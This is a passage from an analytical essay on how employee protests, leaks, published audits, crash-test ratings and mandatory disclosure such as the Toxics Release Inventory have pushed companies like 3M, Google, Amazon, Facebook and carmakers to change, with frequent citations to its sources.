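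The grades depend partly on what companies choose to report. Whole Foods disclosed new progress days before publication, too late to count, which suggests that it still cared about its grade. McDonald's got an F, although its promise on PFAS should have been easy to keep in a country where manufacturers no longer sold these chemicals for packaging. Laboratory tests are a better check on individual promises. The Ecology Center confirmed that receipts from Costco, Target and several other chains were free of bisphenols, as promised, but found BPS, a bisphenol, in 3 of 16 receipts from Whole Foods.

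### 3M's exit from PFAS

3M, which pioneered PFAS in the 1950s, announced in 2000 that it would stop making two of the best-known types, PFOA and PFOS. In December 2022 it promised to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025 and to "work to discontinue" their use in its own products by then.

3M kept the first promise. Its *Operations and innovation* states that the company completed its exit from PFAS manufacturing at the end of 2025. The second promise was weaker, and 3M is far from achieving its aim. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, checked the company's product lists for *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026). It found that 3M had removed PFAS from almost 7,000 products, mostly abrasives and tapes, but that about 14,000 still contained them. The company says these PFAS come from its suppliers.

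Removing a whole class of chemicals often leaves no similar chemical to switch to, which makes removal both useful and difficult. A product-liability lawyer told the Star Tribune that a replacement that makes a seal or gasket leak creates its own safety problem (Star Tribune's *3M on track to quit making PFAS this year* (2025)).

Campaigners had called for an end to PFAS for years, but 3M had stronger reasons to stop. Its announcement cited "accelerating regulatory trends" and changing expectations among stakeholders, a term broad enough to cover customers, investors and neighbours (3M (2022)). The announcement didn't cite lawsuits as a reason, though 3M already faced thousands of them. Since then 3M has agreed to pay more than $10 billion to public water systems, $450 million to New Jersey and, in November 2026, up to $7.35 billion to people who say that polluted groundwater made them ill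 (Boone (2026)). The three deals could total almost $18 billion, or nearly 14 years of PFAS sales at the roughly $1.3 billion a year 3M was making when it announced its exit. 3M is still liable for old pollution after leaving the business, but it stops adding to that liability.

Falling demand is a poor explanation for 3M's decision to stop making PFAS. ChemSec found that sales of 3M-made PFAS more than doubled in 2025, the company's last year of production. Customers may have been stocking up before the supply ended, and 3M declined to explain the rise. Many of these buyers were industrial companies unknown to shoppers, so retailers' purchasing rules had little effect on them. Campaigners probably influenced 3M mostly by helping to bring about the regulations it was trying to stay ahead of.

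## Employees and whistleblowers

Employees with scarce skills have leverage over their employer, because a company that loses the few people who know how to build its main product may need years to replace them. Employees also read the internal research and see which safety measures are not carried out, so they know things that outsiders don't. In the cost model, a threat to resign raises *L*, the loss a company suffers if it refuses, and a leak raises *q*, the chance that outsiders recognize a gesture as empty.

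*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gave an early and fairly optimistic account of the influence AI workers could have because their skills were scarce. It quotes a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that "researchers individually have a lot of power". AI specialists with little experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and employers struggled to replace them. Many also seemed willing to leave on principle. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers.

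Belfield also saw weaknesses in these workers' position. Few belonged to a union, confidentiality agreements silenced people even after they left, and universities were training many more specialists. His best example of success was a protest at Google.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that helped analysts search drone footage for targets. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Google had tried to hide its role by working through a contractor, according to The Intercept (2018).

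Several thousand Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Belfield puts the number at 3,000, while *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives about 4,000. More than 700 academics wrote in support. The Intercept counted nearly a dozen resignations, though *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens.

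On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew its Maven contract. The company kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and by then it had not promised to refuse other military AI work.

Executives had described Maven as only a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that was only about 0.2 percent of the $137 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, took in during 2018. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explained that the contract was also a way into the larger business of selling cloud services to the government. Google therefore gave up more than the contract's revenue, though it could still easily afford the loss.

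### What the weapons pledge changed

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai did not explain how anyone could hold Google to these limits, and he said that noncombat work for the military would continue.

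That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The pledge seemed to influence the decision, though Google may have been unlikely to win the contract anyway.

The phrase "principal purpose" still allowed Google to sell cloud storage and general AI tools to armies, since these aren't weapons. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. The pledge probably kept Google from building targeting software for some years, but there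 is little sign that it slowed the military use of AI.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that companies and countries were competing for leadership in AI in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025)). In the new principles, Google promises due diligence to align with international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called this reference to international law and human rights "almost meaningless". The original pledge had lasted six years and eight months, and nobody outside Google could enforce it.

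### Why a similar protest failed in 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later grew to about a thousand. Some 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract says the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts thought this wording did not bind the Pentagon.

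The 2026 protest was much smaller than the one in 2018. About 4,000 signatures represented nearly 5 percent of Alphabet's employees in early 2018, while a thousand represented about half a percent in 2026. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said in the same article that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

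Protesting had also become riskier. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted work and blocked colleagues, which goes further than signing a letter. But the dismissals showed that Google was willing to lose staff over a protest, and it kept the contract.

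Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. Google lost some revenue when it did so in 2018. In 2026 the rival AI company Anthropic refused terms like those Google accepted, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms. The employees' threat was therefore weaker, and Google had more to lose by giving in to them. Either change alone might have defeated the protest.

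Belfield expected much to depend on the job market, which has since split. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, then cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October. Most engineers had become easier to replace, or at least felt they had, while a few researchers were in greater demand than ever.

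In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, research scientist Alex Turner (2026) says he judged that Google would not care if 100 engineers resigned but might listen to a handful of people it could hardly replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean and sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google went ahead with its own deal and Turner left.

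In August 2026 Dean left too, with several other leading researchers, to found a company. Pichai had met with them several times to try to keep them, so Turner was right about how much they mattered. But no public evidence connects their departure to the Pentagon contract. On the available evidence, the people with the most leverage didn't threaten to use it, though Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify his account, and he may not know what Dean argued in private.

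*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that others did resign over the contracts, including a Google director in June. Google didn't change course. In 2025, Microsoft dismissed several employees who had protested against its work for the Israeli military, but later cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, which drew on leaked documents.

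Some DeepMind staff in London have turned to a union, something Belfield thought tech workers lacked. In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted in a ballot backed seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly. Their demands included restoring the weapons pledge (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks, which went badly. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that on 12 November two unions asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot of about 1,000 employees.

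*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, argues that the staff are in a strong position because DeepMind worries about losing them and has made no layoffs in years. DeepMind responds that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, and could not choose the company's contracts. British law partly supports this, since recognition imposed by the committee covers only pay, hours and holidays. The union would have to win a say over military work by agreement or by threatening to strike.

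### The pauses on police face recognition

In June 2018 Amazon employees asked their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop selling the company's face-recognition software, Rekognition, to police. An anonymous employee later wrote that 450 people had signed the letter. The American Civil Liberties Union was campaigning for the same thing, and audits were finding that such software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Amazon kept selling Rekognition, and in May 2019 a shareholder proposal to halt sales to governments won less than 3 percent of the vote.

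The protests that followed George Floyd's murder in May 2020 led three large technology companies to restrict face recognition. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face-recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its face-recognition service. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. More than 250 Microsoft employees had just asked the company to stop working with the Seattle police.

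The street protests explain the timing, because two years of research and staff letters had not persuaded Amazon to act. Few marchers made demands about face recognition, but the earlier campaigns had given the companies a specific product to withdraw in response. Withdrawing it also cost little, because IBM's face recognition business was small and Microsoft said it had not been selling the software to American police departments.

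The pauses have lasted longer than the protests, with gaps:

| Company | What it promised in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose face recognition | Signed a contract of about $70 million in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | To suspend police use for a year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 and said in 2024 that it was still in force |
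| Microsoft | To make no sales to US police departments until Congress acts | Wrote the ban into its terms, and in 2024 applied it to OpenAI's models on its cloud service |

Amazon's pause applies to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon denied that this broke the pause, pointing out that the software has many uses besides matching faces. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC never joined the pause, so police forces that wanted face recognition could still buy it.

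### Frances Haugen and Facebook's research

Leaks may worry managers more than petitions do. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people who had worked on or overseen the fairness and ethics of AI at 13 companies. All of them named fear of bad press as a major reason companies act, and none mentioned collective action by employees. Some also said companies feared lawsuits that might expose embarrassing documents.

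Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September, and she testified before the Senate in October. One internal slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook correctly objected that the figure described only girls who already had such problems. Outsiders could debate the figure only because Haugen had released the research. Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from normal enforcement of Facebook's rules.

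Two weeks after the first story, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, which, like Apple's photo scanning, had not yet launched. Instagram then added reminders to take a break and tools for parents, and left users and families to decide whether to use them. Facebook also asked its Oversight Board, a semi-independent panel that it funds, to review the exemptions for prominent users, and later adopted part of the board's advice.

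Haugen's main complaint was that Facebook ranked posts by how much reaction they were likely to provoke, which rewarded anger. The company kept ranking posts by predicted engagement, on which its advertising business depends. It made larger changes for teenagers in September 2024, when it began making their Instagram accounts private by default. By then about 40 states had sued it over harm to young people, so Haugen's documents were at most an indirect cause.

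Within weeks of the leak, Facebook also restricted which employees could read internal discussions about safety, much as Google had closed mailing lists after Maven. Both changes made it harder for employees to learn about problems.

Haugen had some legal protection because she also took her documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and alleged that Facebook had misled investors. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law usually has less protection, though whistleblower clauses in newer state AI laws partly fill this gap.

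### Agreements that kept former employees silent

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and gave up what he said was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

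OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed the company to take back shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

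Few companies have conceded as much as quickly as OpenAI did. Two of its best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned days before the report, and the clause threatened the pay of everyone still working there. OpenAI would have had trouble competing with rivals for new hires if it had defended the clause, and dropping it cost almost nothing. The change let people who knew about the risks describe them, though it did not by itself make any AI system safer. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise such concerns openly.

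DeepMind had a similar clause. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She also published her employment agreement, which barred her from disparaging the company for life. By early November Google had said that new employees would not face restrictions after they left, but it left existing contracts unchanged (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026). Employees who already had something to disclose were therefore still bound. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the company was considering amending the older contracts too.

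## Published measurements: crash tests, face-recognition audits and pollution data

Outsiders can test some products for dangers and publish the results, without relying on a leak. For example, they can crash a car into a barrier or run photographs through a face-recognition service. Factory pollution is harder for outsiders to measure, so a law may require companies to report it. A legal duty to publish specified information about a risk, without a duty to reduce it, is called mandatory disclosure.

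Published measurements put the most pressure on a company when they name it and can be compared with its competitors' results. Buyers can then choose the better product, journalists can write about the worst one, and investors can ask why one company does so much worse than another. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), the economist Mark Cohen reports that many corporate environmental managers told him they watched their competitors' figures closely to see where their own company ranked. Published measurements also make it easier to tell when a company has announced a change without improving its results.

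A published measurement only matters if somebody cares about it and can do something that affects the company. Bui (2005) makes this point about pollution in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. A car buyer has a reason to look up a crash rating, but a refinery's toxic releases make no difference to the petrol that drivers buy, and the people breathing the fumes may not be customers. Face recognition has the same problem, since a police department buys the software and other people suffer from its mistakes.

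Companies can also improve the number without improving much else, which engineers call designing to the test. The best-documented example comes from cars.

### The small-overlap crash test

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, began a new frontal crash test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, and the barrier overlaps 25 percent of the car's width on the driver's side. The test imitates hitting a tree, a pole or the corner of another car.

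IIHS already had a test with a 40 percent overlap, and nearly every new car did well in it. The narrower crash is harder to survive because the barrier misses most of the structure designed to absorb an impact, so the cabin takes much of the force. An IIHS study had found that crashes like this made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers whose cars had good ratings in the older test.

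Engineers rate each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on how far the structure pushes into the cabin, what the instruments in the dummy record, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. In the early tests, only about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 percent were poor.

No federal standard required car makers to improve, but IIHS gives awards to the safest models and added the new test to its award criteria in 2013. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). This is a change in the product, the fourth step on the scale from statements to results. Few boycotts have produced a comparable change across an industry in four years.

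### What happened on the passenger's side

IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and ran the same crash on the passenger's side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

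The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open, which could let the passenger be thrown out in a real crash. The Rogue's structure pushed in 10 inches further on the passenger's side, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that both cars had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up less well on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used a stronger material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side only.

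Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals help brace the driver's side of any car. The small gaps in the CR-V and the Tucson could be normal variation between tests. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the car lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

Toyota said the test went beyond federal requirements and that it had chosen to improve the driver's side immediately "rather than waiting to re-engineer both", according to Meier, in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (2016). It added that its newer designs, beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both sides. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, also defended the manufacturers, saying the Institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side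 if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

It is reasonable to put the driver's side first, since every car on the road has a driver and the front passenger seat is often empty. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating had little reason to suspect that it covered only the driver's side.

IIHS also ran the older 40 percent test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. This is the best evidence that the tests themselves had shaped the cars. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, explained that makers sell many of these models around the world, and that testers in countries that drive on the left crash the other side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers had no such reason to build for it on both sides. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 serves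 as its own comparison. It protected its passenger well in the 40 percent test, which testers abroad already ran on that side, but poorly in the small-overlap test, which nobody had previously run there.

### Closing the gap

In response, IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its 2018 top award. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, 10 earned a good rating and none had a marginal or poor structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). Midsize cars aren't directly comparable with small SUVs, but FenderBender (April 2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs had now earned good ratings as well.

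The timing of the changes suggests that some makers were following the tests closely. Kia strengthened the cabin of its Forte for the 2015 models and modified the structure again in cars built after March 2017, according to the IIHS notes beside the car's rating. Ford was slower. It reinforced only the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year, and the car earned a poor rating, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). By 2023 almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

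To check whether better ratings meant fewer deaths, IIHS compared its ratings with police records of frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. For each rating, its researchers divided driver deaths by the number of crashes, and adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and differences between drivers. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The risk was 11 percent lower in cars rated acceptable and 5 percent lower in cars rated marginal. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from bringing the worst cars up to acceptable.

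The crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the 12 percent figure covers all frontal crashes. If small-overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the redesigns helped only in those, the risk in them would have had to fall by almost half (12 divided by 25) to produce the overall figure. That is possible but seems unlikely. A stronger cabin probably helps in other frontal crashes too, and recently redesigned cars may be safer in ways the test doesn't measure. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme. Even so, few other outside efforts to pressure companies have produced evidence of fewer deaths.

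### Naming companies in face-recognition audits

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. Such software usually did badly on groups that were scarce in the photographs used to develop it, so they assembled photographs of members of parliament with a more even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. The software was almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as one in three darker-skinned women.

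The researchers used a procedure borrowed from computer security. In December 2017 they sent each company the results in a paper that named no companies, and they gave the companies time to respond before publishing the names. All three then released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the other two in a little over six months.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether naming companies had made a difference. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each company's error rates for the groups its software handled worst and best.

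| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All the companies Buolamwini and Gebru named improved their software, mostly for darker-skinned women. None had received the test photographs, so they couldn't simply have tuned their software to those faces. However, the first paper contained enough information to assemble a similar set.

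The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Amazon's later results make the case stronger. After the second audit named it, Amazon released a new version. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports that in October 2019 Amazon's gap on the same task was only 0.5 points, measured on photographs of 80 celebrities. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs. Celebrities may be easier to classify than politicians, so Amazon's fall from 31.4 to 0.5 isn't exact. But four companies had now had a large gap, then publicity, then a smaller gap, though IBM's had fallen by only about half.

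### Improvement on the audited task only

In the celebrity test, Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap between groups in guessing whether someone was male or female. When their software estimated age, the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 points, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks on which someone has publicly tested them.

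That is probably right, though age is a hard test of it. The software in general has difficulty estimating age. Amazon's came within eight years of the true age only 58 percent of the time. There was no earlier measurement of age, so the gap might have been closing. Clarifai's gap was 11 points, much smaller than the other two companies', although its overall accuracy was about the same as Amazon's. Its engineers may have had better photographs for estimating age, or they may just have been lucky.

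The bigger problem is that the audits improved how well the software guesses whether someone is male or female, a task that was convenient to measure but only loosely connected to the most serious danger. Police mainly use the software to match a face to a name, and a wrong match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. A 2019 US government study of 189 face-matching algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

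The improvement may also have created a new problem. To make its software fairer, IBM assembled a large collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr. The licences allowed others to use the pictures, but the people in them had never agreed to be in a face-recognition database. Software that sorts faces into male and female can also harm transgender people, even when it is perfectly accurate by the auditors' standard.

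Error rates can depend on who measures them. IBM reported that the new version of its software made mistakes on 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only cases where the software was at least 99 percent confident of its answer. Neither figure is false, but a developer whose application needs an answer for every photograph would get an error rate closer to 17 percent.

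Gender Shades is also the most famous audit of its kind, so judging audits by it risks selection bias. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of audits conducted by academics, journalists, regulators and others, found that audits that lead to real change are fairly uncommon.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the following year the company had a smaller leak at a plant in West Virginia. Americans living near chemical plants wanted to know what was inside the plants. In 1986 Congress responded with a right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory.

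The law applies to factories above a certain size that make or use more than a threshold amount of any chemical on an official list, which at first had about 300 chemicals. Each year, these factories must estimate how much of each chemical they released into the air, water and ground or sent elsewhere as waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures by factory. This law does not limit how much a factory may release.

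The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the figures were news to journalists and investors, and that shares in the reporting companies fell, relative to what the market would have predicted, on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

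Local newspapers continued to use the data for decades. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions. Reported releases fell by 43 percent from 1988 to 1999.

These findings suggest that companies cut their toxic releases because they had to publish embarrassing figures and investors punished the worst polluters. However, nobody had kept records of releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the fall. The government spent very little and did not order companies to cut releases. More than 30 other countries later agreed to set up similar registers.

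### Was it disclosure or regulation?

Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, tested the story on oil refineries. Refineries are among the largest sources of toxic releases and reported some of the steepest falls. They also can't easily switch to unlisted chemicals, because more than 90 percent of what goes into a refinery is crude oil.

She began with the share prices. An event study usually treats each company as a separate piece of evidence, which is fair if the events happen on different days. The EPA published everyone's figures at once, and oil companies' shares tend to rise and fall together for reasons that have nothing to do with toxic chemicals. If *N* companies have returns with an average correlation of *r*, the uncertainty in their average return grows by a factor of

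√(1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

On the first announcement day, shares in about 50 petroleum companies with refineries in the inventory fell by an average of 0.7 percent more than expected, with a standard error of 0.3 points. If the companies' returns had a correlation of even 0.1 (a hypothetical figure), the standard error would be about 2.4 times as large, or 0.73 points, and the fall would be indistinguishable from chance.

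Bui treated all the reporting companies as one portfolio and compared it with petroleum companies that didn't have to report. Across nine years of announcements, she found no reliable difference between the two. Companies that reported rising releases did no worse than those that reported falling ones.

Bui identified the same flaw in Hamilton's method and in Konar and Cohen's. The flaw casts doubt on whether the average share price fell, but it doesn't easily explain Konar and Cohen's other finding, that falls in share price predicted which companies later cut their emissions. If the falls had been random noise, they should not have predicted the cuts. The falls still may not have caused the cuts, since investors may have marked down the heaviest polluters, which may also have had the most cheap cuts available.

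The refineries did get cleaner. Between 1988 and 1995, their toxic air releases fell by about 40 percent while the industry's output rose. They used more of the main listed chemicals but let less of them escape. Toxic releases into water rose by more than half, but that increase was less than 3 million pounds, compared with a fall of about 42 million pounds in air releases.

Much of the fall that people credited to the inventory may have been a side effect of separate air-pollution rules. Refineries already had to limit ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, and those that spent more on doing so also released fewer toxic chemicals into the air. Refineries in areas that failed to meet national air-quality standards, where the rules are stricter, released 2.6 pounds less of these chemicals per barrel of daily capacity, compared with an average of 8.7 pounds.

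Bui then compared refineries across states. Those in states that had added more reporting, technical advice or grants to the federal programme were no cleaner than those in states that had added nothing. In states that had set a numerical target for cutting toxic releases, refineries were much cleaner once the target was in place, by 10 pounds or more per barrel of daily capacity. Extra reporting had no apparent effect, which suggests that more information is not enough by itself.

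Disclosure may still have caused part of the improvement indirectly, by helping state governments set targets. They could hardly have done so for chemicals that nobody was tracking, and Bui thinks this is the most likely way the inventory influenced refineries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that nearly all of the EPA's programme offices relied on the inventory's figures.

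Refineries may not be typical, since few industries faced such strict rules on ordinary air pollution, and a by-product of those rules would be smaller elsewhere. But research on other industries points in a similar direction. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a research project for the EPA by Stavins and Miller, found no sign that having to report led chlorine makers to adopt cleaner technology. It also used data on about 31,000 plants and found that factories cut their releases by 30 percent more than others in states that made them write detailed plans for reducing toxic chemicals and report their progress every year. The factories did not have to follow their plans, so this is fairly light regulation, but it requires more than publishing a number.

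Cohen took a more favourable view in 2001, four years before Bui's paper. He had no doubt that the inventory had caused companies to improve, though he admitted that nobody fully understood how. Local activism is one possible explanation, because releases fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. But those states may also have been quicker to pass strict rules, so this pattern doesn't settle the disagreement.

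### Whether the neighbours noticed

If the inventory worked by informing the public, people living near factories should have reacted to it, and house prices are one way to check. Bui and a colleague looked at repeated sales of the same houses in Massachusetts and found no sign that buyers paid attention to the reported releases. A large fall in a neighbourhood's toxic releases raised prices by half a percent at most. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, studied what happened when the government required more industries to report, and concluded that households did change their beliefs about local pollution. Both findings could hold if people respond when they first hear about a polluter but not to small changes in the figures each year.

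Part of the trouble may be how the EPA presents the data. A resident has to find the database, look up a factory, and work out whether 10,000 pounds of one chemical is worse than 500 pounds of another. By contrast, drinking water suppliers in the United States have had to send their customers a yearly report since the late 1990s, covering contaminants in their own water and any breach of the legal limits. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that these reports improved compliance, particularly among larger suppliers. Customers can't usually switch to another water company, so the suppliers were probably responding to the prospect of complaints, and perhaps of attention from regulators.

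### Companies that count their own pollution

Factories report their own figures to the Toxics Release Inventory, whereas crash-test engineers measure what happens to the car. During the years Bui studied, the EPA checked only about 50 plants at a time. Companies often revised their figures afterwards, and some reported totals smaller than the sum of the amounts they were supposed to add up. Researchers usually ignore the first year's data because they consider it unreliable.

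Deliberate concealment seems to be less of a problem than the reporting thresholds. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount. If its use drops just below that amount, its releases disappear from the public record, even if they have barely changed. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year. The next year, it releases 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second falls below the threshold. The public figure drops from 1,000 pounds to 495, although the true figure may be as high as 995.

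Massachusetts makes factories report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, which let the researchers estimate how often factories stopped reporting because they had dropped below the reporting thresholds. This may account for up to 40 percent of the state's apparent fall in releases. That upper limit assumes that each factory kept releasing the same amount of a chemical indefinitely after it stopped reporting it. If the same share applied to the whole country, which nobody has shown, the national fall of 43 percent would shrink to about 26 percent, still a large improvement.

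Ignoring the thresholds distorts rankings more than totals. When the researchers sorted factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds could put a factory in the wrong group 45 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness because the pressure on companies is supposed to come from comparing them.

Cohen points out that a company could also move down the list by selling the dirtiest part of its business and buying the same materials from the new owner, in which case the pollution would continue under a less familiar company's name.

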